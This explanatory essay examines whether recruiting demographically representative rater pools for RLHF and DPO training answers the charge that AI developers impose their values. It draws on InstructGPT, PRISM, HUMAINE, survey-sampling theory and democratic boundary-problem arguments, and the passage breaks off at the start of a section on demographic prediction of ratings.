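# Demographically representative rater pools and the charge that designers impose their values on AI

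## Raters, training labels and the charge of imposed values

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting which words are likely to follow the words before them. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, a stage called pre-training. The pre-trained model can continue almost any passage in almost any voice, but it is not yet an assistant. To make it one, developers collect human judgements about which answers are better and adjust the model towards the preferred kind. The people who give these judgements are raters (many papers call them annotators or labellers). The developer typically hires and pays them and writes their instructions.

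People ask chatbots many questions that have no agreed answer, such as those about abortion, immigration and energy policy. The charge of imposed values is that developers, by shaping how a model answers, settle contested moral questions for everyone who uses the model or is affected by it. One proposed remedy is to recruit a rater pool whose demographics match those of the users, a nation or the world. How much this could achieve depends on how raters' choices affect the model.

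### From a click to a model's behaviour

In July 2022, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote guidelines for its human reviewers that include the example of a user asking for an argument for using more fossil fuels. *Response to OpenAI's How AI Systems Should Behave Who Gets to Decide*, by the blogger Boucher (2023), quotes them. Human judgements usually shape the model's replies through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives the simplest outline of this process, in which raters rank answers, the developer combines the rankings, a second model learns to predict them, and the language model trains against those predictions.

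Usually, raters first write good answers themselves, and the language model learns to imitate them. The trained model then produces several candidate responses to each prompt. For the fossil-fuel request, these might be (A) a one-sided case for more fossil fuels, (B) the same case with a closing paragraph on climate damage, (C) a survey of both sides, and (D) a polite refusal. The rater ranks the four answers without writing an opinion on energy policy, and her ranking gives six pairwise comparisons, such as A over B and A over C.

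The next step is aggregation, which turns many raters' judgements into one training signal. If six of ten raters prefer A to B, the developer can record the majority's preference as a single label or keep all ten judgements as separate records. If only one rater sees each comparison, the judgements are combined later, when the developer fits a single mathematical function to all the raters' choices.

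That function is the reward model. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$, a prediction of how good a rater would find the answer. Developers commonly link the numbers to the clicks through the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

If the developer keeps all ten judgements, the best fit puts A ahead of B by ln(6/4), or about 0.41 points. If the developer keeps only the majority's verdict, the data omit the four dissenting judgements, and training on this pair alone would keep widening the gap. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the one she rejected, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns a gap in scores into a probability. The loss is 0.69 when the two answers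 have equal scores and 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points.

In the last step, fine-tuning, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A penalty, weighted by a number β, grows as the model moves away from its starting point. In theory, the best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. So if A and B began equally likely and A scores 0.41 higher, the model chooses A over B 60% of the time with a β of 1, and about 98% of the time with a β of 0.1. Real training only approximates this solution, but the arithmetic shows that the strength of a preference in the model depends on the developer's choice of β as well as on the raters.

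A shorter route now exists. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that one can run the formula for the best solution backwards. Given a trained model $\pi$ and its starting version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the reward that would have produced $\pi$ is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, the term cancels, and the developer can fit the language model directly to the comparisons. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each time a rater chooses A over B, training raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, with a stronger adjustment if the model currently ranks B higher. In experiments on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue,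 with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as existing methods. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with simpler implementation and steadier training.

DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning used in RLHF, but it still aggregates raters' comparisons. The choice of raters therefore has more or less the same consequences under both methods.

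### How suspicion fell on the raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) did more than any other document to draw attention to raters. It describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked four to nine answers for each of 33,000 prompts. The final stage used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels, because a reward model scored the answers in place of the raters. The preferences of a few dozen people could therefore shape replies to requests that none of them had seen.

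A voluntary, anonymous survey drew 19 replies, so one person accounts for about 5%.

| Characteristic | Answers of the InstructGPT raters who replied |
|---|---|
| Gender | male 50.0%, female 44.4%, non-binary or other 5.6% |
| Ethnicity (adds to more than 100%) | Southeast Asian 52.6%, White 31.6%, Latinx 15.8%, Black 10.5%, East Asian 5.3%, Indigenous 0%, Middle Eastern 0% |
| Nationality | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17%, seven other nationalities about 5% each |
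| Age | under 25: 26.3%; from 25 to 34: 47.4%; from 35 to 54: about 21%; from 55 to 64: 5.3%; older: none |
| Highest education | high school 10.5%, undergraduate degree 52.6%, master's degree 36.8% |

The raters are young and highly educated, and they do not mirror the population of any nation or the world. They also do not look much like the staff of an American technology company, so if their judgements resembled the researchers', the selection procedure is a better explanation than shared demographics. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with the researchers' labels, with a soft cut-off at 75% on both tasks. The researchers also scored candidates' replies to sensitive prompts, looking for about 6 out of 7. Finally, they asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive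 speech, because they wanted a team with broad coverage but for legal reasons could not hire by demographic category.

Ouyang and colleagues also influenced the raters through the instructions, which they wrote and revised during the project, and by answering questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They also named other influences, including the customers whose prompts they used, who had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the model that a model shaped by these influences would not necessarily match the preferences of any broader group.

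Instructions to raters could affect both their rankings and the model's behavior. When raters were producing training data, the researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers reversed these priorities, so the raters' rankings could change even if their values did not. The researchers also suspected that InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning a readiness to admit uncertainty.

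Some evidence, however, indicates that InstructGPT learned more than the quirks of its 40 training raters. Other raters, from the same vendors but without the screening test, preferred it to its predecessor GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did. Reward models fitted to four-fifths of the training raters predicted the preferences of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for raters they were fitted to. This evidence is weak on contested questions, because requests for a moral judgement made up only 1.1% of the prompts used to train the reward model, and requests for opinionated content 7.7%. Raters can agree on what makes a good summary and still disagree about abortion. Even on this mostly uncontroversial material, two training raters agreed only 72.6% of the time, and most comparisons had a single rater because of cost, which made disagreements hard to see.

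InstructGPT remains the standard case. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses it to raise open questions about how developers select raters, guide them and combine their feedback. Human raters are now one of several points at which values enter a model. In 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a written statement of how its models should behave, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public feedback as one input to revising it. Coyne describes a growing use of AI feedback, in which a language model ranks responses, sometimes by applying written principles that people have chosen.

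### Applying rules or giving a view

Whether a rater's own values reach the model depends on what the developer asks her to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of labelling. In prescriptive labelling, the developer writes down one belief about the right answer and raters apply it. This suits a social media company that needs software to enforce its content policy. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own views, and the data work like a detailed survey of beliefs, which is useful to a researcher studying how people differ over what counts as hateful.

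In their experiment, they randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The prescriptive group answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. A control group got the prescriptive question and a short definition, but no further guidance. Average agreement between raters was 73.9% in the descriptive group, 93.7% in the prescriptive group and 72.5% in the control group. Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement (0 means no better than chance, 1 means complete agreement), was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 respectively.

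Two raters gave different labels about 6% of the time under detailed rules, compared with about 26% when they were free to use their own judgment. The disagreement between raters limits how much replacing one with another can change the data, so the composition of a pool matters much less under detailed rules. The control group's results suggest that raters fall back on their own views when guidance is thin, even if the developer intends to prescribe how they label. The experiment did not vary the demographics of the groups, and a yes-or-no question about hate speech is simpler than ranking four essays on energy, so the exact figures should not be applied to preference data, though the direction of the effect probably holds there.

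In the fossil-fuel case, according to the passage that Boucher quotes, OpenAI told reviewers in its guidelines that the assistant should comply and give the argument "without qualifiers". Reviewers who followed that rule would rank answer A first, whether they were coal miners or climate campaigners. If the developer instead asked only which answer is best, the campaigners might well rank B or D first while the miners still chose A. The number of miners and campaigners the developer hires matters only in this second case.

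Real projects fall between these two conditions. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) apply the distinction to the data developers use to shape language models. They class OpenAI's guidelines for ChatGPT reviewers as prescriptive. They class several datasets from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as descriptive, because its researchers mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. InstructGPT mixed the two approaches. Its raters had pages of criteria, which ended with an instruction to use their best judgement where the criteria conflicted.

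Rules never fully remove the rater's influence, because guidelines have gaps. Röttger and colleagues cite earlier work on hate speech in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias in the labels without eliminating it. They therefore advise using a diverse group of raters even for prescriptive work. Still, a pool's composition can affect which values reach a model only to the extent that the instructions, and the checks that enforce them, leave raters free to express their own.

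### Three readings of the charge

People who say that developers impose their values may mean different things. One complaint is that the content of the model's answers reflects the designers' values. Users make this complaint when they post screenshots of replies they find slanted. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) acknowledged that users had shared outputs they considered politically biased or offensive. This complaint can in principle be tested by comparing the model's answers with the views of its designers and of other people.

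Another complaint, about procedure, is that designers decide without giving those affected a say. This objection would stand even if the decisions were good. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) accepts something close to it, stating at the start that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. It reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide whose views largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements. The agreement is relevant to the complaint about content but does not answer the procedural one, because a person can agree with a rule and still object that nobody asked her. The survey and the resulting changes are relevant to procedure, though how much say a survey gives anyone is an open question.

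The third complaint is that people have no real alternative. If anyone could switch between many assistants with different values, or adjust them, a slanted one would be more an annoyance than an imposition. In a passage of its 2023 post reproduced in *OpenAI writes a (vague) blog explaining how they plan to adjust ChatGPT*, OpenAI treated building "a single, monolithic AI system" as a breach of its commitment to avoid undue concentration of power. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier suggested training models that different groups could adapt to their own values. They added that such models might still affect the wider society, and that it was hard to ensure that every group could opt out of processes that may harm it. People who never use a chatbot may still be affected by how their employer or government uses one.

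One complaint can apply where another does not. If designers' values happened to match the public's, the complaint about content would not apply, but the complaint about procedure still would. If the market had dozens of assistants, each built by insiders who consulted nobody, users could choose among them but would have no say in how any of them was built.

### The remedy as an argument

The idea of answering the charge through the choice of raters predates ChatGPT. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper that reported the demographics of 21 raters, argued that where people may disagree about what a model should do, "it's important for members of groups that will be impacted by the model" to be among the raters. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers suggested that "a larger set of societal stakeholders" (quoted by Coyne) could take part in decisions about alignment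 data. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which collected ratings from 1,500 people and included census-matched samples for two countries, calls for "more human voices adjudicating alignment norms". OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI*, which announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic process, made a related appeal for decisions shaped by "diverse perspectives reflecting the public interest", though it concerned the rules for AI systems, not the hiring of raters.

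Some of these proposals call only for including members of affected groups, which is a weaker demand than matching a census. The full demographic version is as follows.

1. On contested questions, a model's answers follow the preferences of the raters whose judgements train it.
2. At present developers choose and instruct raters in ways that make those preferences a stand-in for the developers' own.
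3. A rater pool that matches a target population in its demographics will hold that population's values in roughly the same proportions.
4. Aggregation and training carry the values of the pool into the model without serious distortion.
5. When the judgements of such a pool determine how a model answers contested questions, the target population has settled those questions and the developer has not.
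6. Therefore, a developer who trains a model on the judgements of a demographically matched pool does not impose its own values on that population.

Premises 1 to 4 address the complaint about content, and premise 5 addresses the complaint about procedure. An advocate who also wants to answer the complaint about alternatives needs another premise, that people who cannot avoid a model have less to object to when people like them helped shape it.

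## What makes a rater pool representative, and of whom

Premise 3 of the argument is that a rater pool with the same demographics as a population will also have roughly the same mix of values. This is a claim about sampling, and survey statisticians have separate terms for several things people mean when they call a pool "representative".

The target population is the group the pool is supposed to mirror, such as all adults living in Britain. The sampling frame is the list from which the recruiter can draw raters, usually the members of a website where people sign up for paid online tasks. However carefully the recruiter selects raters, they cannot include anyone who is missing from the frame.

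In a probability sample, the researcher draws people from a list by lottery, so everyone on the list has a known chance of selection. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares this to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook stirs well. The lottery serves the same purpose as stirring because a person's opinions cannot affect her chance of selection. In a quota sample, the researcher instead sets a number for each category, such as 20 people over 65 in a pool of 100, and accepts volunteers until each category is full. A demographically matched rater pool is typically a quota sample from an opt-in panel, a group of people who chose to sign up.

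Post-stratification weighting makes a similar correction after data collection. If people over 65 are 20% of the target population but only 10% of the pool, the analyst gives each of their judgements a weight of 2 and each younger rater's judgement a weight of about 0.89. A developer could do the same in training by multiplying each rater's contribution to the loss by that rater's weight.

Quotas and weights both depend on the people in the pool resembling the people outside it within each category. Suppose that 40% of a country's over-65s think a chatbot should discuss assisted dying, but 70% of those on an online panel do, because people who do paid tasks on the internet are more at ease with computers. A quota will produce the right number of over-65s, but about 70% of them will still hold that view. Weighting can make the overall result less accurate, because it gives more influence to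 a few unusual older people. Extra quotas help only if they are based on the traits that make volunteers different.

### How a small bias defeats a large pool

Meng worked out exactly how far the average judgement in a pool lies from the average in the population. Let $G$ be 1 for a person who prefers answer A to answer B and 0 for a person who does not, and let $R$ be 1 for everyone in the pool and 0 for everyone else. With $n$ people in the pool, $N$ in the population and $f = n/N$,

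$$\bar{G}_n - \bar{G}_N = \rho_{R,G} \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_G$$

The left-hand side is the error, the share preferring A in the pool minus the share preferring A in the population. On the right, $\sigma_G$, which Meng calls problem difficulty, is the standard deviation of the judgement across the population. It is zero when everybody agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when a yes-or-no question splits people evenly, so contested questions are the hardest to get right. The middle term, data quantity, is zero when the pool contains the whole population and grows as the pool becomes a smaller fraction of it.

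The remaining term, $\rho_{R,G}$, measures data quality. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the pool and preferring A. If people who prefer A are more likely to be in the pool, $\rho_{R,G}$ is positive and the pool overstates support for A.

The pool's average of $G$ equals the population average of $R \times G$ divided by $f$, the population average of $R$. Subtracting the population average of $G$ leaves the covariance of $R$ and $G$, divided by $f$. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two variables' standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, which gives the formula. These steps don't depend on how people came to be in the pool, so the formula holds for both lotteries and volunteers.

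With a pool of 1,000 raters, a population of 250 million adults and an evenly split question, the middle term is 500 and $\sigma_G$ is 0.5, so the error is 250 times $\rho$. In a lottery, $\rho$ is typically around $1/\sqrt{N}$, here about 0.00006, so the typical error is 1.6 percentage points, the usual sampling error for 1,000 people. If people who prefer A are 22% more likely to volunteer, the pool splits 55 to 45 and the error is five percentage points, although $\rho$ is only 0.0002.

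Hiring more raters of the same kind does not make the pool more representative. With 10,000 volunteers and the same 22% difference in willingness, the pool still splits 55 to 45, but the conventional margin of error falls from about three points to one, so the developer becomes more confident in a wrong number. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox and illustrates it with the 2016 US presidential election, for which he estimated a correlation $\rho$ of about −0.005 between responding to a large survey and reporting a vote for Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than those from a simple random sample of about 400.

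Researchers can rarely measure $\rho$, because they rarely know the true average in the population. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception, since US health authorities counted doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) compared the official count with two very large surveys. A survey that a Carnegie Mellon University group ran with Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, and the US Census Bureau's Household Pulse collected about 75,000. By May 2021 the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points and the Household Pulse by 14. For the Facebook survey, the identity gives a $\rho$ of only about 0.01, but even with that small a correlation, a random sample of eight people would typically be as accurate.

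The Facebook survey weighted its answers by age and gender, and the Household Pulse survey also weighted by education and ethnicity, but the errors remained. A panel of about 1,000 people run by the polling company Ipsos, which recruits members by randomly sampling addresses, was accurate.

The two large surveys are only analogous to rater pools, because they drew random samples from incomplete frames instead of filling quotas with volunteers. But their trouble arose at a stage that opt-in panels share, when people either respond or don't. Oxford Sparks' *Key surveys overestimate COVID-19 vaccination rates in the USA* explains that even a random sample can have a lot of bias because of who is willing or able to respond. A developer who fills quotas from volunteers has at least as much reason to worry about this bias, and has no official count of moral opinions to check the result against.

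The identity applies to averages, and a reward model is a more complicated function of the ratings, so the identity gives the error in the data but not in the trained model's behaviour. Meng also stresses that data quality depends on the purpose. The same pool might have a $\rho$ near zero when raters judge which summary is clearer and a large $\rho$ when they judge whether a chatbot should give moral advice.

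### Representative pools and diverse pools

A representative pool contains groups in the same shares as the target population, while a diverse pool contains many groups in whatever shares. People often use the words interchangeably, but the two aims can conflict. If a minority makes up 10% of a population, a representative pool of 100 includes ten of its members, and an estimate of the minority's opinion on an evenly split question has a typical error of about 16 points. Including fifty members in the pool of 100 reduces the error to about 7 points, but if the developer then counts every rater equally, the minority has five times its share of influence over the result. The diverse pool is better for learning what each group thinks, and the representative one is better for learning what the population as a whole prefers.

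When Kirk and colleagues built PRISM, they wanted the British and American samples to be representative and the rest of the pool to be diverse. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research studies, at £9 an hour. The recruits were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. For the United Kingdom and the United States, Prolific supplied samples matched to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they set country quotas to spread recruits across world regions, with at most 100 places per country, and balanced men and women where they could.

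Raters first completed a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted a language model to behave. Nearly all agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful. They agreed much less on whether it mattered that a model was aligned with their values. The average answer was 54 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a wide spread.

The raters then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each rater was asked to hold two conversations on any topic, two related to her values, and two on something controversial in her community. Up to four models answered her opening message, and she scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show it to her. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at a time for her to score. The labelling was descriptive, meaning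 that raters had no guidelines on what made an answer good.

Who gets recruited depends heavily on the sampling frame. Prolific had about 111,600 members who were fluent in English, and two-thirds of them were in the United States or the United Kingdom. All the eligible members in Africa lived in South Africa. The resulting pool had 77 residents of New Zealand but none of India or China, which together have more than a third of the world's population.

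Even the census samples missed their targets. Two cyberattacks on the study's website interrupted some raters' sessions, and Prolific refilled their places, but many of the interrupted raters later came back to finish. When places fill slowly, as those for people over 65 do, Prolific gives them to other groups. It also matches age, ethnicity and gender separately, so a sample can have the right number of women and the right number of Black people but too few Black women.

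White and middle-aged people were overrepresented in the American sample of 386. The British sample of 341 was closer to the census. Kirk and colleagues resampled both to improve the match, but found no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to include. The resampled groups shrank to 230 Americans and 243 Britons, and still missed the census shares of some groups by up to about seven percentage points. Discarding people also made the samples less reliable on everything the census categories do not cover. Kirk and colleagues suggest that future work should also control for education, income and political affiliation.

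PRISM acknowledges that its pool as a whole still skews White, Western and educated. About 65% of the raters were White and 59% had a university degree. Nearly 99% of the text is in English, and all the raters were crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, who had chosen this task. Perhaps the most striking skew is in religion. Just over half of the raters described themselves as non-religious, though most people in the world have a religion. The pool had 31 Muslims and five Hindus. On a question where religious belief makes a difference, the majority view in PRISM could easily be the opposite of the majority view in the world.

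PRISM dates from 2023, and larger projects have followed, including Community Alignment, a multilingual preference dataset, and HUMAINE, an evaluation that compares demographic groups' ratings of models. PRISM is still unusually useful here because it links every rating to a detailed profile of the rater, so researchers can change the makeup of the pool and see what effect that has.

### What happens when the pool changes

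The raters chose what to talk about, so Kirk and colleagues grouped their opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted who raised each one. About 11% of the relationships were statistically significant at a threshold where chance alone would produce about 1%. Women and non-binary people talked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people talked more about elections and travel, and people from every other region asked about abortion less than Americans did.

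The effects were limited, however. Of the small clusters of very similar messages, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would produce. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Even when people asked the same thing, they still disagreed about the answers.

If raters write the prompts, the makeup of the pool affects which questions enter the training data as well as which answers they prefer. A pool with few Americans would produce fewer judgements about abortion, whatever its members thought of it.

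Kirk and colleagues next tested whether different people prefer different models. They ranked all 21 models by treating each comparison as a step from the losing model to the winning one and calculating how much time a long random walk would spend at each model. They then recalculated the ranking for parts of the pool. Among raters born in the United States, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places. Among those born in Asia, one of the Llama models fell seven, and among those born in Africa, a Mistral model rose seven.

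These shifts are suggestive, but they rest on small samples. The whole pool had 60 people born in Asia and 118 born in Africa, 91 of them South African, and Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings. The type of conversation also mattered. The open model Zephyr did well on controversial topics and poorly on ordinary ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. A developer with a perfectly representative rater pool could still choose the wrong model if the raters were given the wrong mix of questions.

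In the experiment most relevant to the charge of imposed values, Kirk and colleagues varied who chose the model for everyone. They drew a small group of raters, picked the model that the group rated highest, and measured how well it suited the whole population and particular sections of it. They repeated this many times for each of seven kinds of group: representative samples of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and samples of 100 made up only of men, only of white people, or only of people aged 45 and over. They measured welfare by the average rating people gave the chosen model and by how often people picked it when it was among the opening answers.

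Larger representative samples were less likely than smaller ones to choose a poor model, which matters when a developer relies on a few dozen raters. Samples drawn from a single group tended to choose models that suited people outside that group less well. In the American data, a representative group of 100 did better for the population than a group of 100 men, meaning that it was at least as likely to reach any given level of welfare.

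The result for white raters supported representative pools less clearly. Judged by the average welfare of the whole American sample, a group of 100 white people appeared to choose at least as well as a representative group of 100, but the white group's choice left non-white people worse off. The average for a mostly white population can look fine, or even improve, while a minority loses. A developer who tests a rater pool only by average satisfaction would therefore see no reason to include the minority.

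No model came close to pleasing everybody. In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being the rater's choice when it appeared with three others picked at random, compared with 25% by chance alone. A rater's chance of preferring it to all 20 rivals can only be lower. If everyone had to use the same model, even a perfect sample would therefore leave most people with one that was not their favourite.

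The groups in the experiment chose among finished models and did not train one, so the experiment cannot show how much of a pool's preferences would survive training. The people who chose and the people whose welfare the researchers measured also came from the same Prolific sample, so the experiment shows what happens when a pool is too small or leaves out a group within that sample, but it cannot detect errors that come from the sampling frame. Kirk and colleagues also could not rule out that some raters scored a badly behaved model highly because it was more entertaining to talk to, in which case the ratings would not accurately reflect what people want from an assistant.

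### Which population should the raters represent?

A developer can hardly set demographic quotas for raters without choosing which population they should represent. The obvious candidates are the model's current users, the citizens of a country, everyone the model affects, and the world's population.

Current users are easy to sample because the developer can draw raters at random from its list of accounts. The answers also affect them most directly. But users select themselves, so if a model's tone drives religious people away, a new sample of users will approve of the tone. Early users of a product also tend to differ from later ones, and a pool of users excludes the non-users whom the model affects.

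A rater pool that represents a country's citizens is easier to defend when the state decides how a model may behave within its borders, and a national census provides the figures for quotas. Such a pool is less suitable for a company that offers one model in many countries. It also leaves out foreign residents, who may use the same model at work as their neighbours do.

Choosing whom a rater pool should represent is an instance of what political theorists call the boundary problem, the question of who should belong to the group that makes a democratic decision. A vote cannot settle this question, because somebody must first decide who may vote. *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* quotes the political theorist Frederick Whelan, who concluded that democratic theory cannot itself resolve disputes about boundaries, because democracy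 is a method for a group that already exists. A developer who asked a panel of raters to choose the target population would face the same problem when choosing the panel.

Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* sets out the main answers theorists have proposed. The all-affected principle gives a say to all and only those whom a decision affects. The all-subjected principle gives it to those whom the decision binds, as a law binds the people under it. The affinity principle gives it to people who share national, social or cultural ties.

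It is less clear what it means to be subject to a chatbot than to a law, since a chatbot cannot fine or imprison anyone. A person who can close the window and use a rival product is not subject to it in any ordinary sense, but a benefits claimant whose caseworker must follow a model's advice is much closer to being so. Under the subjection principle, the right population would therefore depend on where an organisation uses the model and how much choice people have. The affinity principle would favour separate national or cultural pools, each perhaps with its own model, and would give no guidance on how to settle a single set of answers for all of them.

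The all-affected principle is hard to apply, though it sounds like the natural one for AI and is close to OpenAI's early argument that members of affected groups should be among the raters. *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (Goodin, 2007) shows that who is affected by a decision depends on its outcome, which in turn depends on who takes part in making it. Suppose a developer is deciding how a chatbot should handle requests about assisted dying. If the chatbot refuses them all, the people affected are mainly patients and families who wanted information. If it argues for changing the law, everyone who lives under that law is affected. The developer would need to know what the raters will decide before knowing whom to recruit.

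Goodin avoids the circle by including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which means virtually everybody in the world on virtually every question. This may not be absurd for a widely used model, but the all-affected principle then requires a world sample, and no recruiter has a sampling frame for that. PRISM set out to cover every region but reached no residents of India or China. A global pool would also give the most populous countries most of the influence, and people in small countries could object that a remote majority, rather than a remote developer, was now imposing its values on them.

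In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius points to two related problems that also arise for rater pools. The first is competence, or how much knowledge and rationality a person needs to take part. Developers answer this whenever they screen raters with a test, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, because someone has to decide what counts as passing. The second concerns people who cannot take part but will be affected, such as future generations. Children are another example, since PRISM admitted only adults and a census-matched adult pool would also exclude them.

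Valentini argues that neither affectedness nor subjection gives the right answer in every case, because the values that justify democracy, including equality, self-determination, peace and security, vary in weight with the circumstances. If that is right, a developer has to give moral and political reasons for each choice of population.

The choice can reverse a majority even if nobody changes their mind. An example, with invented figures for one country, is the question of whether a doctor should be allowed to help a terminally ill adult die.

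| Age group | Share of adult citizens | Share of the model's users | Would say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| 35 and over | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Everyone who would say yes | 49% | 58% | |

A perfectly representative pool of citizens would oppose assisted dying by 51 to 49, but an equally representative pool of users would support it by 58 to 42 because the users are younger. If the developer also serves a neighbouring country with three times as many adults, 30% of whom would support assisted dying, support across the two countries would be about 35%.

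Meng's identity measures the distance between a pool and a population that somebody has already chosen, so it cannot show which of these figures is right. The pool of users has no error as a sample of users and an error of nine points as a sample of citizens. A developer who can choose the target population after seeing the ratings can therefore pick the majority it prefers, even if every rater answers honestly. Announcing the population in advance would prevent this, but the developer's choice of population could still determine the answer to a contested moral question.

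## Which characteristics to balance the pool on

A developer who has chosen a target population still has to decide which of its characteristics the pool should match. People differ in age, faith, income, handedness and much else, but a recruiter can set quotas for only a few characteristics. Age, ethnicity and gender are common choices, as in PRISM's census-matched samples, probably because census tables and recruitment platforms already supply them. Whether they are good choices depends on how well they predict people's judgements.

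Suppose that group A approves an answer 70% of the time and group B 50% of the time. If B makes up 10% of the pool, the pool approves the answer 68% of the time. If the recruiter raises B's share to 30%, approval falls to 64%. The groups are 20 points apart and B's share has changed by 20 points, and the product of the two is the four-point shift. With any number of groups,

$$\text{error} = \sum_g (s_g - p_g)\, m_g$$

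where $s_g$ is a group's share of the pool, $p_g$ is its share of the target population and $m_g$ is the proportion of the group that approves. The formula assumes that the raters from each group judge as the rest of their group would, which volunteers may not.

A characteristic therefore matters in proportion to the gap between groups' judgements multiplied by the error in their shares of the pool. Handedness presumably doesn't matter, since left-handed and right-handed people have no obvious reason to judge answers differently. Even a characteristic with a large gap needs no quota if the groups' shares of the pool already match their shares of the population. The recruiter can check the shares by counting the pool and comparing it with a census, but usually doesn't know the gap.

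### Age, politics and ethnicity in HUMAINE

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) measured such differences in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. For their project HUMAINE, 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States compared 28 language models. Each participant picked a topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant chose the better model or declared a tie, first on four qualities, such as reasoning and communication style, and then overall.

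The recruiters filled 22 strata: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the United States and five in the United Kingdom. Petrova and colleagues then fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties. It assigns each language model a general skill level and adds adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics.

On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's model Magistral Medium came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. On this evidence, a developer who could set only one quota would set it on age.

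These numbers are weaker evidence about contested questions than they may appear. Participants chose their own topics, and a language model classified 71.5% of the conversations as requests for information. The most common subjects were health, sport, technology and cooking. Older and younger people may well like different styles of explanation without disagreeing about abortion. When asked which model did better on trust, ethics and safety, participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons, compared with 10% when asked which was better overall. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become equally safe, or that ordinary conversations give people little chance to judge.

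Ranks also exaggerate small differences. Many of the lower-ranked models had scores too close to tell apart, so a slight change in approval could move one of them several places. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in the conclusion that demographic samples matter. They have published the data, so others can check the result. They did not stratify by gender or education, so HUMAINE cannot show whether either matters more than age.

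### How well demographics predict a rating

Other researchers have asked how well a person's demographics predict their ratings. Most of them studied offensive language, because its datasets include many people's ratings of the same posts and record the raters' demographics.

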